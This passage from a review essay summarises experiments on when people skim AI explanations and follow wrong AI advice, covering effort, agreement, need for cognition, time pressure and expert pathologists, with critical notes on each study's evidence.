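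Ratings of how easy an explanation is to understand can miss such errors too. In *Explanation Navigator*, the full chatbot made people much better at recognising the limits of the feature importance chart, but it did not significantly change how easy they found the chart to understand.

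## When do people skim or skip explanations without being hurried?

Nobody was hurrying the clinicians who skipped explanations because they found them long, obvious or unrelated to their work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people make such choices by weighing effort against benefit. On their account, a person who receives AI advice can accept it with almost no effort, or can engage with the task by working out the answer alone or using the explanation to check the advice. Engaging takes more effort but catches some mistakes. People choose whichever option seems more worthwhile, often without consciously comparing them.

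Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and each correct answer earns 50 cents. Someone who checks every answer and catches every mistake earns an extra 10 cents per task on average (0.2 × 50), so checking makes sense if they would do that work for 10 cents. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking adds an average of only a fifth of a cent per task, which justifies almost no effort.

This could explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people estimated the calories in a photograph of food, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. To check the list, they had to estimate every ingredient themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help more when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

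### The maze experiments

They tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers and a simulated AI. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one that connected to the start. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

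In the first experiment, with 340 people, those who saw only suggestions accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighted routes made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but they reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with an estimated effect of 1.74. If that figure is in log odds, as seems likely from its form, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in hard mazes were almost six times as high without the route. People who saw the routes also solved more of the hard mazes.

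The difference between medium and hard mazes is less certain than it looks. The estimate for medium mazes also suggested less overreliance, at 0.92, but its 95% interval, −0.31 to 2.08, included zero. That interval overlaps with the one for hard mazes, 0.89 to 2.76, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the effect was larger in hard mazes. The easy mazes provide little evidence either way, because the researchers kept only those that all their pre-testers had solved unaided, which left few mistakes for an explanation to prevent.

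The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right") that 170 new participants had to trace on the maze themselves. In medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlighted routes had, and about as many as people with no explanation. The comparison groups came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to written directions or highlighted routes.

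A small third experiment made the AI's mistakes in hard mazes very obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three, so the result rests on roughly 45 decisions. It is also weak evidence for the cost-benefit account, because people notice a blue line whether or not they have decided that checking is worthwhile.

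The last two experiments are better evidence that people choose how much effort to put in. In one, 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the pay was higher, and highlighted routes again reduced overreliance.

In the other study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and also getting an explanation for fewer credits. The offer with an explanation started at 50 credits, then rose to 75 if they declined it or fell to 25 if they accepted. After five choices, the final offer showed how much pay they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and in medium mazes about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. The sums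 were tiny (19 credits came to about two cents), but people were more willing to do without an explanation when it was hard to use or when the task was easy.

None of the five experiments measured reading. When participants accepted a wrong suggestion, the researchers inferred that they hadn't checked the route, but some may have checked it badly.

A highlighted route is also an unusually good explanation, because it gives a person everything needed to check whether the answer is right. The bar chart of one loan decision doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind don't necessarily let people judge whether a prediction is true. By their account, someone who skips one may be choosing sensibly, since even careful reading might not reveal a mistake.

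### When the AI agrees with them

People also seem to read less when the advice does not surprise them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that participants would read them. Participants often spent very little time on the explanations, so the researchers analysed that instead.

Participants saw a table of facts about a university student, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer (an answer-first design). Each person judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group of 72 got no explanation. The other three saw how much each fact had counted towards the suggestion, as highlighting in the table (74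 people), a bar chart (63) or written text (74).

In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. In the second round of data collection, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, asking participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. But the explanation came with the easiest case, which everyone had already got right, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

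Across the study, participants spent 54% as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. The pattern held in all four groups, including the one that saw no explanation, so at least part of the difference must be time spent reconsidering the answer.

Compared with people who had no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. The two slowest formats were also the most persuasive. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the text. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the groups differed in more than format, because the bar chart and text groups took part in the second round, which used a trained model's suggestions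 instead of the first round's hand-set ones.

When the AI disagreed with participants and was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer 34% of the time, which the researchers count as overtrust. When it disagreed and was right, they switched 48% of the time. The rest of the time they kept their wrong answer, which the researchers count as undertrust.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
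|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 34% | 48% |
| With AI experience | 32.3% | 47.1% |
| Without AI experience | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| Text, with AI experience | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Text, without AI experience | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Bar chart, with AI experience | 59.0% | 53.0% |

People who had used AI before followed its advice less often than people who hadn't, whether the advice was right or wrong. This looks more like general scepticism than better judgement. The text persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people who saw the bar chart did slightly worse, switching more often to wrong advice than to right advice.

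The last three rows should be read cautiously, because the researchers report the rates without testing whether explanations helped each group tell right advice from wrong. The overall rates are also close to the experienced group's, so people without AI experience must account for only a small share of the cases.

### What reading time can and cannot show

The time someone spends on an explanation is an unreliable measure of how carefully they read it. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the fastest final answers were the most accurate. Participants were right 75.1% of the time when they answered in under two seconds, and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20. Thinking for longer probably didn't make them less accurate. People answer quickly when a case is easy or when the AI agrees with them, and that agreement makes the answer more likely to be right.

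Slowing down doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistake. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier research in which people took longer over cases where the AI was wrong, but got fewer of those cases right.

Someone who spends a long time on an explanation may be checking it, confused by it or gradually being persuaded by it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how hard these are to tell apart. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and some also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

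The explanations appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Participants could answer only once the text was complete, which is when the timer started. Those who read the extremely persuasive explanations took longest to answer but were no more accurate than the other groups. They may have been rereading the text, puzzling over its exaggerated language or talking themselves into agreeing. The response times are consistent with all three possibilities.

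People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions. Much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups occurred when the AI was wrong. Making people wait for the whole text did not help them tell good advice from bad.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) gave eye-tracking glasses to 19 intensive-care doctors, who treated a mannequin and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations. Doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to show whether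 that difference was real. The doctors noticed that something was wrong, but the study did not clearly show that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

The doctors' reports of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people which parts of a screen they relied on.

Looking at an explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 people worked with AI advice on shift plans. They spent a median of 18.8% of their looking time on the advice when it had no explanations and 23.7% when it did, which left a smaller share for everything else, including the plans.

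A better sign of checking is whether people go back and forth between the advice and the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, counted how often 56 medical students and doctors did this while looking for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The AI was wrong in six of 24 cases. Half of the participants could open a card describing where on the X-ray to look and what to look for. When the AI was wrong, this group moved between the advice and the X-ray more often than the group without cards, and looked at the X-ray for longer.

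Some extra looking was expected because the card told people to look at the X-ray, but that instruction doesn't explain as easily why the difference was clearest when the AI was wrong. The result also fits the cost-benefit account, because the card made the advice easier to check.

### Do people who enjoy thinking read more carefully?

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." People with high scores should find checking an explanation less burdensome, so one would expect them to read more and catch more mistakes.

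Some earlier studies are consistent with this. Swaroop and colleagues cite a nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which high scorers made better use of the AI's information. In another nutrition study, by Gajos and Mamykina, high scorers learned more from explanations that came without a recommendation.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no such advantage. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, with a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision. Participants worked without AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Among those who saw explanations, people with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate and found the task about equally difficult. The researchers split participants at the median score, which can separate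 people with nearly identical scores, but they also found no difference when they used the full range of scores.

The researchers had also expected low scorers to rank the explanation last when asked what had mattered most to their decisions. But both groups ranked it second, after the details of the application and ahead of the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. In a further analysis, participants ranked the explanation last when the AI reported high confidence, and the explanation tied with the AI information when the AI reported low confidence. The two results are hard to reconcile because both come from the same rankings, divided in different ways.

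Their study of job applications, *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), let participants decide whether to request the data or the AI's help. Again, need for cognition made no difference to accuracy or overreliance. People who asked for help were less confident than those who didn't. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may lower confidence, but people may equally have asked because they were already unsure.

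*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) then combined data from both studies and did find a difference in cases where the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Among people with low need for cognition, those who saw an explanation of the individual case copied the AI's mistake less often (11%) than those who saw a more general explanation of the model (28%). Among people with high need for cognition, the pattern reversed (24% after the individual explanation and 17% after the general one). The researchers suggest that people who enjoy thinking may engage more deeply with an explanation and end up rationalising the AI's mistake.

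The evidence for this idea is thin. The analysis covers only 133 decisions, the result just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), and the data are not independent of the two earlier studies. The percentages are also uncertain, because the coefficients in the paper's regression table imply much higher rates of copying for the job task, falling from 81% to 62% for low scorers and rising from 67% to 80% for high scorers. The direction of the effect is the same, but its size is unclear.

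The maze experiments give it a little support. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations depended on need for cognition in hard mazes, but in an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people who scored higher on need for cognition. If high scorers tend to check the answer anyway, an explanation that makes checking easier helps them less.

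So the studies conflict on whether need for cognition matters and, where it does, on who benefits. Cau and Spano think task complexity may be one reason. Judging food from pictures is easier than weighing a loan application with 11 details, and a task may become so demanding that enjoying thinking no longer helps. None of these studies reports how long high and low scorers spent reading, so they can't show whether high scorers read explanations more carefully.

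People's decision-making habits are more directly linked to how they read explanations. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 people to separate facts about food from myths with an AI's help. Those who tended to leave decisions to others relied more on the AI and spent less time on its explanations, while those who tended to gather information thoroughly before deciding spent more time on them. These are correlations, and the extra time is ambiguous in the same way as in the other studies.

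### Which conditions have the most support?

From the strongest evidence to the weakest, people who are not hurried seem to skim or skip an explanation when:

1. **Using it takes too much effort for what it offers.** Vasconcelos and colleagues varied this directly, registered most of their predictions in advance and found that people would give up less pay for explanations that were harder to use. The main doubt is whether the result extends beyond mazes to explanations that can't prove an answer wrong.
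2. **The advice matches what they already think.** The halved response times and the missed instruction both point this way. But they come from one exploratory study, and the researchers did not control when the AI agreed with people.
3. **Little depends on being right.** Higher pay reduced overreliance in one controlled experiment, which did not measure whether people had read more.
4. **They tend to leave decisions to others.** The sample was large, but the evidence is a correlation with reading time.
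5. **The AI seems sure of itself.** This rests on participants' own rankings, which were inconsistent.

Low need for cognition doesn't yet belong on the list.

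## Do people follow wrong advice more often when hurried?

If people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, they should check less when time is short, and so follow more of the AI's wrong advice. Swaroop and colleagues tested this in two experiments with online workers in the United States.

### The alien clinic

Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien they saw a list of symptoms, a set of rules called a treatment plan, and several medicines to choose from. In one puzzle the alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. The AI recommended tranquillisers, and its only explanation was that the alien had low blood pressure.

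The alien's list of symptoms didn't include low blood pressure, an intermediate symptom that participants had to work out from the rules. Under one rule, brain fog was enough to cause low blood pressure. Under another, an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure could take tranquillisers. Anyone who read those two rules could confirm that tranquillisers worked.

But it might not have been the best one. Some aliens had two medicines that worked, and the better one was whichever used more of the listed symptoms. Here, vitamins also worked, but they used three symptoms and tranquillisers used four. To be sure of the best answer, participants had to check the other medicines too, and the explanation didn't help them do that.

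Participants scored one point for choosing the best medicine, half a point for a second-best one and nothing for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a participant who always followed it would average about 0.70 points. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of faulty recommendations on which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. They counted second-best recommendations as faulty, so this measure covers more than following wrong advice.

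Participants under time pressure saw two countdown timers, one for the session and one for the suggested 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then kept counting into negative numbers, but overrunning had no penalty. Participants without timers had equally long sessions and were also supposed to treat as many aliens as possible. They had some reason to hurry too, so the experiments compare more time pressure with less.

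### Switching the pressure on and off

The first experiment had 159 participants. Some worked without AI, some saw the AI's advice before answering, and some answered before seeing it. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each alien. Everyone worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with timers and shifts without.

When the advice came first, overreliance averaged 0.51 in the shifts without timers and 0.56 in the shifts with them. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

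However, the averages don't show how participants' pace changed during the session. Those who started without timers worked more slowly in that first shift than in their next untimed shift, which came after a timed one. They seem to have learned to work fast and kept doing so after the timers were gone. If so, people were hurrying in many of the "unhurried" shifts, which would make any effect of the timers look smaller than it was.

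People also get faster at puzzles with practice, and the researchers don't separate practice from the lasting effect of the timers. Another sign that the timers changed how people worked is that overreliance in the first shift predicted who would overrely later only when that shift was timed. But the analysis of untimed first shifts included only 41 people, so it could have missed a real link.

### Hurried and unhurried groups

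Swaroop and colleagues recruited new participants for the second experiment. Each of the 316 people worked one 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for people without timers and the second is for people with them.

| Group | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
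| Answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixed | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.44 |
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | not applicable |

When the AI's advice came first, people under time pressure gave the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 41% for people without timers. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

The evidence that answering first protected people from overreliance is less clear. Among participants with timers, overreliance was significantly higher when they saw the advice first than when they answered first. Without timers, there was no significant difference. But the researchers don't report directly testing whether time pressure raised overreliance more in one design than in the other. Judging by their standard errors, the difference between the two increases (0.18 and 0.08) could be due to chance.

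In the mixed group, overreliance fell slightly under time pressure. The researchers link this to the loss of a scarcity effect. Without timers, people who saw advice first only some of the time relied on it more than people who always saw it, but with timers this difference disappeared. In the first experiment, however, the mixed group's overreliance rose with the timers, from 0.59 to 0.65. The clear evidence that hurry increases overreliance therefore comes from only one of the three groups that had AI advice.

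It is also unclear how much of the increase involved wrong medicines, because the 2024 paper doesn't report separately how often people followed the AI's wrong answers and its second-best ones. The researchers' follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), does separate them, though everyone in it worked with timers. In its first experiment, the half of participants who overrelied least gave the AI's answer 58% of the time when it was second-best, but only 22% of the time when it was wrong. They had apparently checked that the medicine worked and didn't look for a better one. If time pressure leads more people to do this, overreliance will rise even if nobody prescribes more wrong medicines.

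Some answers may also have matched the wrong advice by coincidence, which a study can't rule out when people see the advice before answering. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge this in the follow-up and expect coincidence to raise everyone's match rate by about the same amount. That is reasonable when everyone works under the same conditions, but people working alone scored much lower with timers than without, so hurried people probably match wrong advice by chance more often.

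The answer-first group offers a rough check because its members gave their first answers without help, so chance matches should show up in their results too. Their overreliance rose by only 0.08, which suggests coincidence doesn't explain the whole rise of 0.18 in the advice-first group.

### Why hurrying can pay

The averages for the advice-first group can be converted into illustrative counts for a typical 20-minute session. The researchers did not report these counts.

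| In 20 minutes | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles finished | about 16 | about 29 |
| Faulty recommendations seen (40%) | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Faulty recommendations followed | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Points scored | 12.2 | 21.7 |

The hurried participant follows more than two and a half times as many faulty recommendations as the unhurried one. About half of the increase comes from doing more puzzles. If overreliance had stayed at 0.41, someone who finished 29 puzzles would have followed 4.8 faulty recommendations.

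The same participant also scores almost twice as many points. The average score per puzzle barely fell, partly because only 40% of puzzles had faulty advice, so a rise of 0.18 in overreliance affects about seven puzzles in every 100. Some of those answers would still have earned half a point.

Hurried people also had good reason to rely on the AI, because they did badly without it. Working alone with timers, they averaged 0.51, well below the 0.70 they could have earned by copying every recommendation. Those who saw the advice at the start averaged 0.74 and were slightly faster. The unaided groups were small (about 40 people in all), so the size of their drop is uncertain, but the general pattern fits earlier research. Lieder and Griffiths, who study how people choose between ways of thinking, cite studies in which people used quick rules of thumb under time pressure and more accurate methods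 when they had longer. In a reasoning experiment reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, accurate AI advice reduced the harm from time pressure, while faulty advice lowered accuracy whether or not people were hurried.

Outside a game, whether hurrying pays depends on what a mistake costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a way to find the point where saving time stops being worthwhile, called the break-even defect cost. It is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors that get through. Lijo uses it to compare work done with and without AI, but it can also compare hurried with unhurried work. In the advice-first group, people with timers saved 35 seconds per puzzle and followed 0.072 more faulty recommendations per puzzle (0.4 × 0.18):

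35 / 0.072 ≈ 486 seconds

So hurrying saves time overall if each extra faulty recommendation people follow takes less than about eight minutes to put right. Giving a fictional alien the wrong treatment takes no time to put right. If a pharmacist confirms a harmful dose, the consequences could take days to deal with. Much of that work would fall to other people, while the pharmacist's own records would still show more prescriptions checked.

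This also means that overreliance can rise under time pressure without a rise in overtrust. Participants with timers may have trusted the AI no more than the others did, but decided they didn't have time to check it as often. Mistakes also had little effect on their pay. Swaroop and colleagues paid seven dollars to everyone who passed the practice questions and gave a three-dollar bonus only to the top performer in each condition.

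*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, an experiment registered by Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), should give a better idea of how much stakes matter to hurried people. Participants count objects in pictures with advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, and each task has a time limit. They earn 25 cents for a correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one, depending on their group. Even at the highest penalty, someone who copied every recommendation would gain about four cents per task on average. The researchers had posted no results when they last updated the registration, in September 2026. Because everyone has a time limit, the experiment cannot show the effect of hurry itself.

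### Who follows the faulty advice

Some people overrelied much more than others, and fairly consistently. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups, one that overrelied more and one that overrelied less. Participants' group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. Dividing people in half always produces two groups, so the division can't show that there are two distinct kinds of people.

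The half who overrelied less, the "not-overreliers", scored higher than people working alone and higher than the AI would have scored alone. With timers, the overreliers also did better than people working alone, but not significantly better than the AI. Part of the difference between the groups follows from how they were defined, since copying faulty advice lowers a person's score. To reduce that problem, the researchers also sorted people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half, and the pattern mostly held.

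In the follow-up, Swaroop and colleagues found a quick way to identify overreliers. They gave participants two easy puzzles with deliberately wrong advice, and from the responses alone they put 92% of people in the right group.

When asked afterwards how the task had felt, overreliers reported less effort than the other participants. They also reported feeling less pressure in the first of the follow-up's two experiments, and the difference in the second was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Everyone had the same timers, so the people who copied the most faulty advice were apparently not the ones who felt most rushed. Perhaps accepting the advice relieved the pressure, or perhaps they cared less about the task to begin with. Need for cognition remained an uncertain predictor of overreliance, as overreliers scored significantly lower on it in the first experiment but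 not in the second.

What people had got used to also affected how often they followed wrong advice, even among those who were careful at first. In the follow-up's second experiment, some people classed as not-overreliers on the two test puzzles went on to see mostly advice-first puzzles. They then accepted wrong medicines 41% of the time, compared with 18% for similar people who kept getting a random mix of arrangements.

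In the 2024 data, the two halves also differed in how the order of advice and answer affected their scores on hard puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues made hard and easy puzzles look alike, so participants couldn't tell at a glance which ones needed more time. In the mixed group with timers, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The not-overreliers scored about the same on hard puzzles with either order, and were faster with advice first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to overreliers' scores, and they were faster with advice first.

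This fits the idea that answering first helps people who would otherwise accept the AI's answer without much thought. But the researchers present it as exploratory, and the comparison probably covers only about two dozen overreliers, each of whom would have seen only three or four hard puzzles in each arrangement.

### What the explanation contributed

The experiments measured answers and response times, but not whether participants understood the explanation. Participants did not have to predict the AI's next recommendation or say how "low blood pressure" related to tranquillisers. A hurried participant who copied a faulty recommendation may have ignored the explanation, misread the rules, or read the explanation and confirmed that the medicine worked but missed a better one. The increase in overreliance could include all of these cases, so it is not evidence that time pressure makes people's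 understanding more superficial.

Everyone who saw a recommendation also saw an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether hurried people would have followed more wrong advice without the explanation. Swaroop and colleagues leave that for later research. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which combined several kinds of pressure with different explanations, found that explanations sometimes offset the harm from pressure.

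The explanation was also unusually easy to check. Within a minute, a participant could find the two rules and see whether the medicine worked. Hurry might do more harm when people can't check an explanation so directly, as with the loan officer's bar chart, because they would have to look for evidence elsewhere and might not bother. Or it might do less harm, because they would lose little by skipping the explanation.

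The puzzles were new to everyone, and all the information needed to solve them was on the screen, so professional training like a pharmacist's played no part. Swaroop and colleagues write that they do not know whether experts would behave the same way under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts relied more on an AI's advice when short of time, but their measure combined reliance on right and wrong advice, so the experts may not have followed more wrong advice.

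## Why do studies of time pressure disagree?

Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure copied more of an AI's faulty answers, but not every study of time pressure and AI advice has found the same. Other researchers have set time limits for inspecting luggage, estimating tumour cells, solving puzzles and writing code. Some found that hurried people relied on the advice more, and others that they relied on it less or about as much. In two of the studies, the result depends on which of the paper's measures one uses.

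### More dependence and more mistakes

The idea that time pressure makes people depend on machines predates today's AI. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), for the same increase in dependence.

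*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes how time pressure could help. With plenty of time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they went along with the aid and did at least as well as it did. In Tunstall and Rice's own experiment, this benefit was smaller when the target was easy to find, presumably because people could find it without help.

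Time pressure can lead people to accept more good advice as well as more bad advice, so researchers measuring its effect on overreliance have to look separately at cases where the advice is wrong.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. An AI gave its prediction without an explanation. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true in the 15 practice cases. It was right in only 58% of the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had deliberately reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in blocks of nine.

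Participants followed 52% of the planted mistakes when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. Each figure covers only about 94 decisions, and the estimated effect of each extra second could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the limit, although by the paper's accuracy figure the AI was wrong in seven of them. Extra time seems to have helped only where people knew enough to spot the mistake.

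Rastogi and colleagues explain the result by anchoring. People start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it as they think, and they stop too soon when time is short. The paper also contains a formula for how someone might combine the evidence, the advice and their prior expectations. For this task it can be written as:

odds of "fail" = record^α × advice^β × prior^γ

Each term is the odds of "fail" based on one source of information. Someone who weighs every source properly has exponents of 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1.

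Suppose the student's record favours "fail" by four to one, the AI's "pass" counts three to one the other way, and the person had no prior expectation. The odds of "fail" are 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3, so the person says "fail". Now suppose hurry halves the weight of the record, so that α is 0.5. The odds become 2 × 1/3, or about 0.7, and the person says "pass". They follow the AI's mistake because they took in less of the record, even though they gave the AI's advice the same weight as before. Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of β, but their experiment can't distinguish between people giving more weight to the AI's advice and people giving less weight to the record.

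Participants also couldn't move on until the time for each case had run out. Someone who decided after five seconds had little to do for the other 20 but look again. A pharmacist who decides early can start on the next prescription instead, so extra time may help her less than it helped the participants.

Greinecker's master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (2025), is one of the few studies to vary both time limits and explanations. In it, 239 people looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures while an AI suggested whether he was there. Half of the decisions had a time limit. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the AI's confidence, mock-ups of the highlights used to show which parts of an image influenced a model, or both.

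Under time pressure, people were less accurate and less confident, and they trusted and complied with the AI more. The highlights also increased trust and compliance, and made people faster but not more accurate. Compliance rose mainly when the AI correctly said that Waldo was there and when it wrongly said that he wasn't, possibly because people can confirm a highlighted Waldo at a glance but have to search the whole picture to check that he is absent. Greinecker worries that a doctor could likewise accept an AI's claim that a patient has no tumour.

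### Ten seconds for a tissue image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. These estimates matter because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants, who do this work for a living, were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of laboratory staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience.

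The experts first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen, along with example images and markings on the cells the AI had detected. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far an expert's final estimate was from the first one and from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

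If an expert's first estimate was 30%, the AI's was 50% and the expert's final estimate was 42%, the index is 12 / (8 + 12), or 0.6. Zero means the expert kept the first estimate, and one means they adopted the AI's. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). At those averages, an expert who starts 20 points away from the AI would move 10.8 points towards it with the countdown, compared with 9.6 without.

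An expert who ignored the AI completely would still score above zero on the index if they happened to judge the image differently two weeks later. Someone who moved from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, would score 0.25. Estimates were also rougher under time pressure. When the experts worked alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. This could raise the index even if nobody relied on the AI more.

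A second analysis predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's weight fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This doesn't establish that time pressure made experts rely more on the AI, because a rougher first estimate would also predict the final one less well. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change between estimates was noise. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same averages, 0.49 and 0.55, but they apparently come from the same experiment, so they aren't independent confirmation.

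Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led experts to abandon a correct judgement. They called an estimate correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common type of DNA sequencing needs. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone went wrong with the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In another 29 cases, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake.

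The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the share of wrong advice that people followed in other experiments. The count is also too small to rule out a real change in frequency, as the researchers acknowledge.

The 19 mistakes made under time pressure were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 for the other 19. But the errors varied so much within each group that this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report it without testing whether it is statistically significant.

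### An AI that people could choose to ask

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* introduces the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The paper's figures support a narrower conclusion than the claim, in one of its analyses, that time pressure increases surrender.

In three experiments for the paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short rationale.

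The first experiment, with 359 people, had no time limit. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

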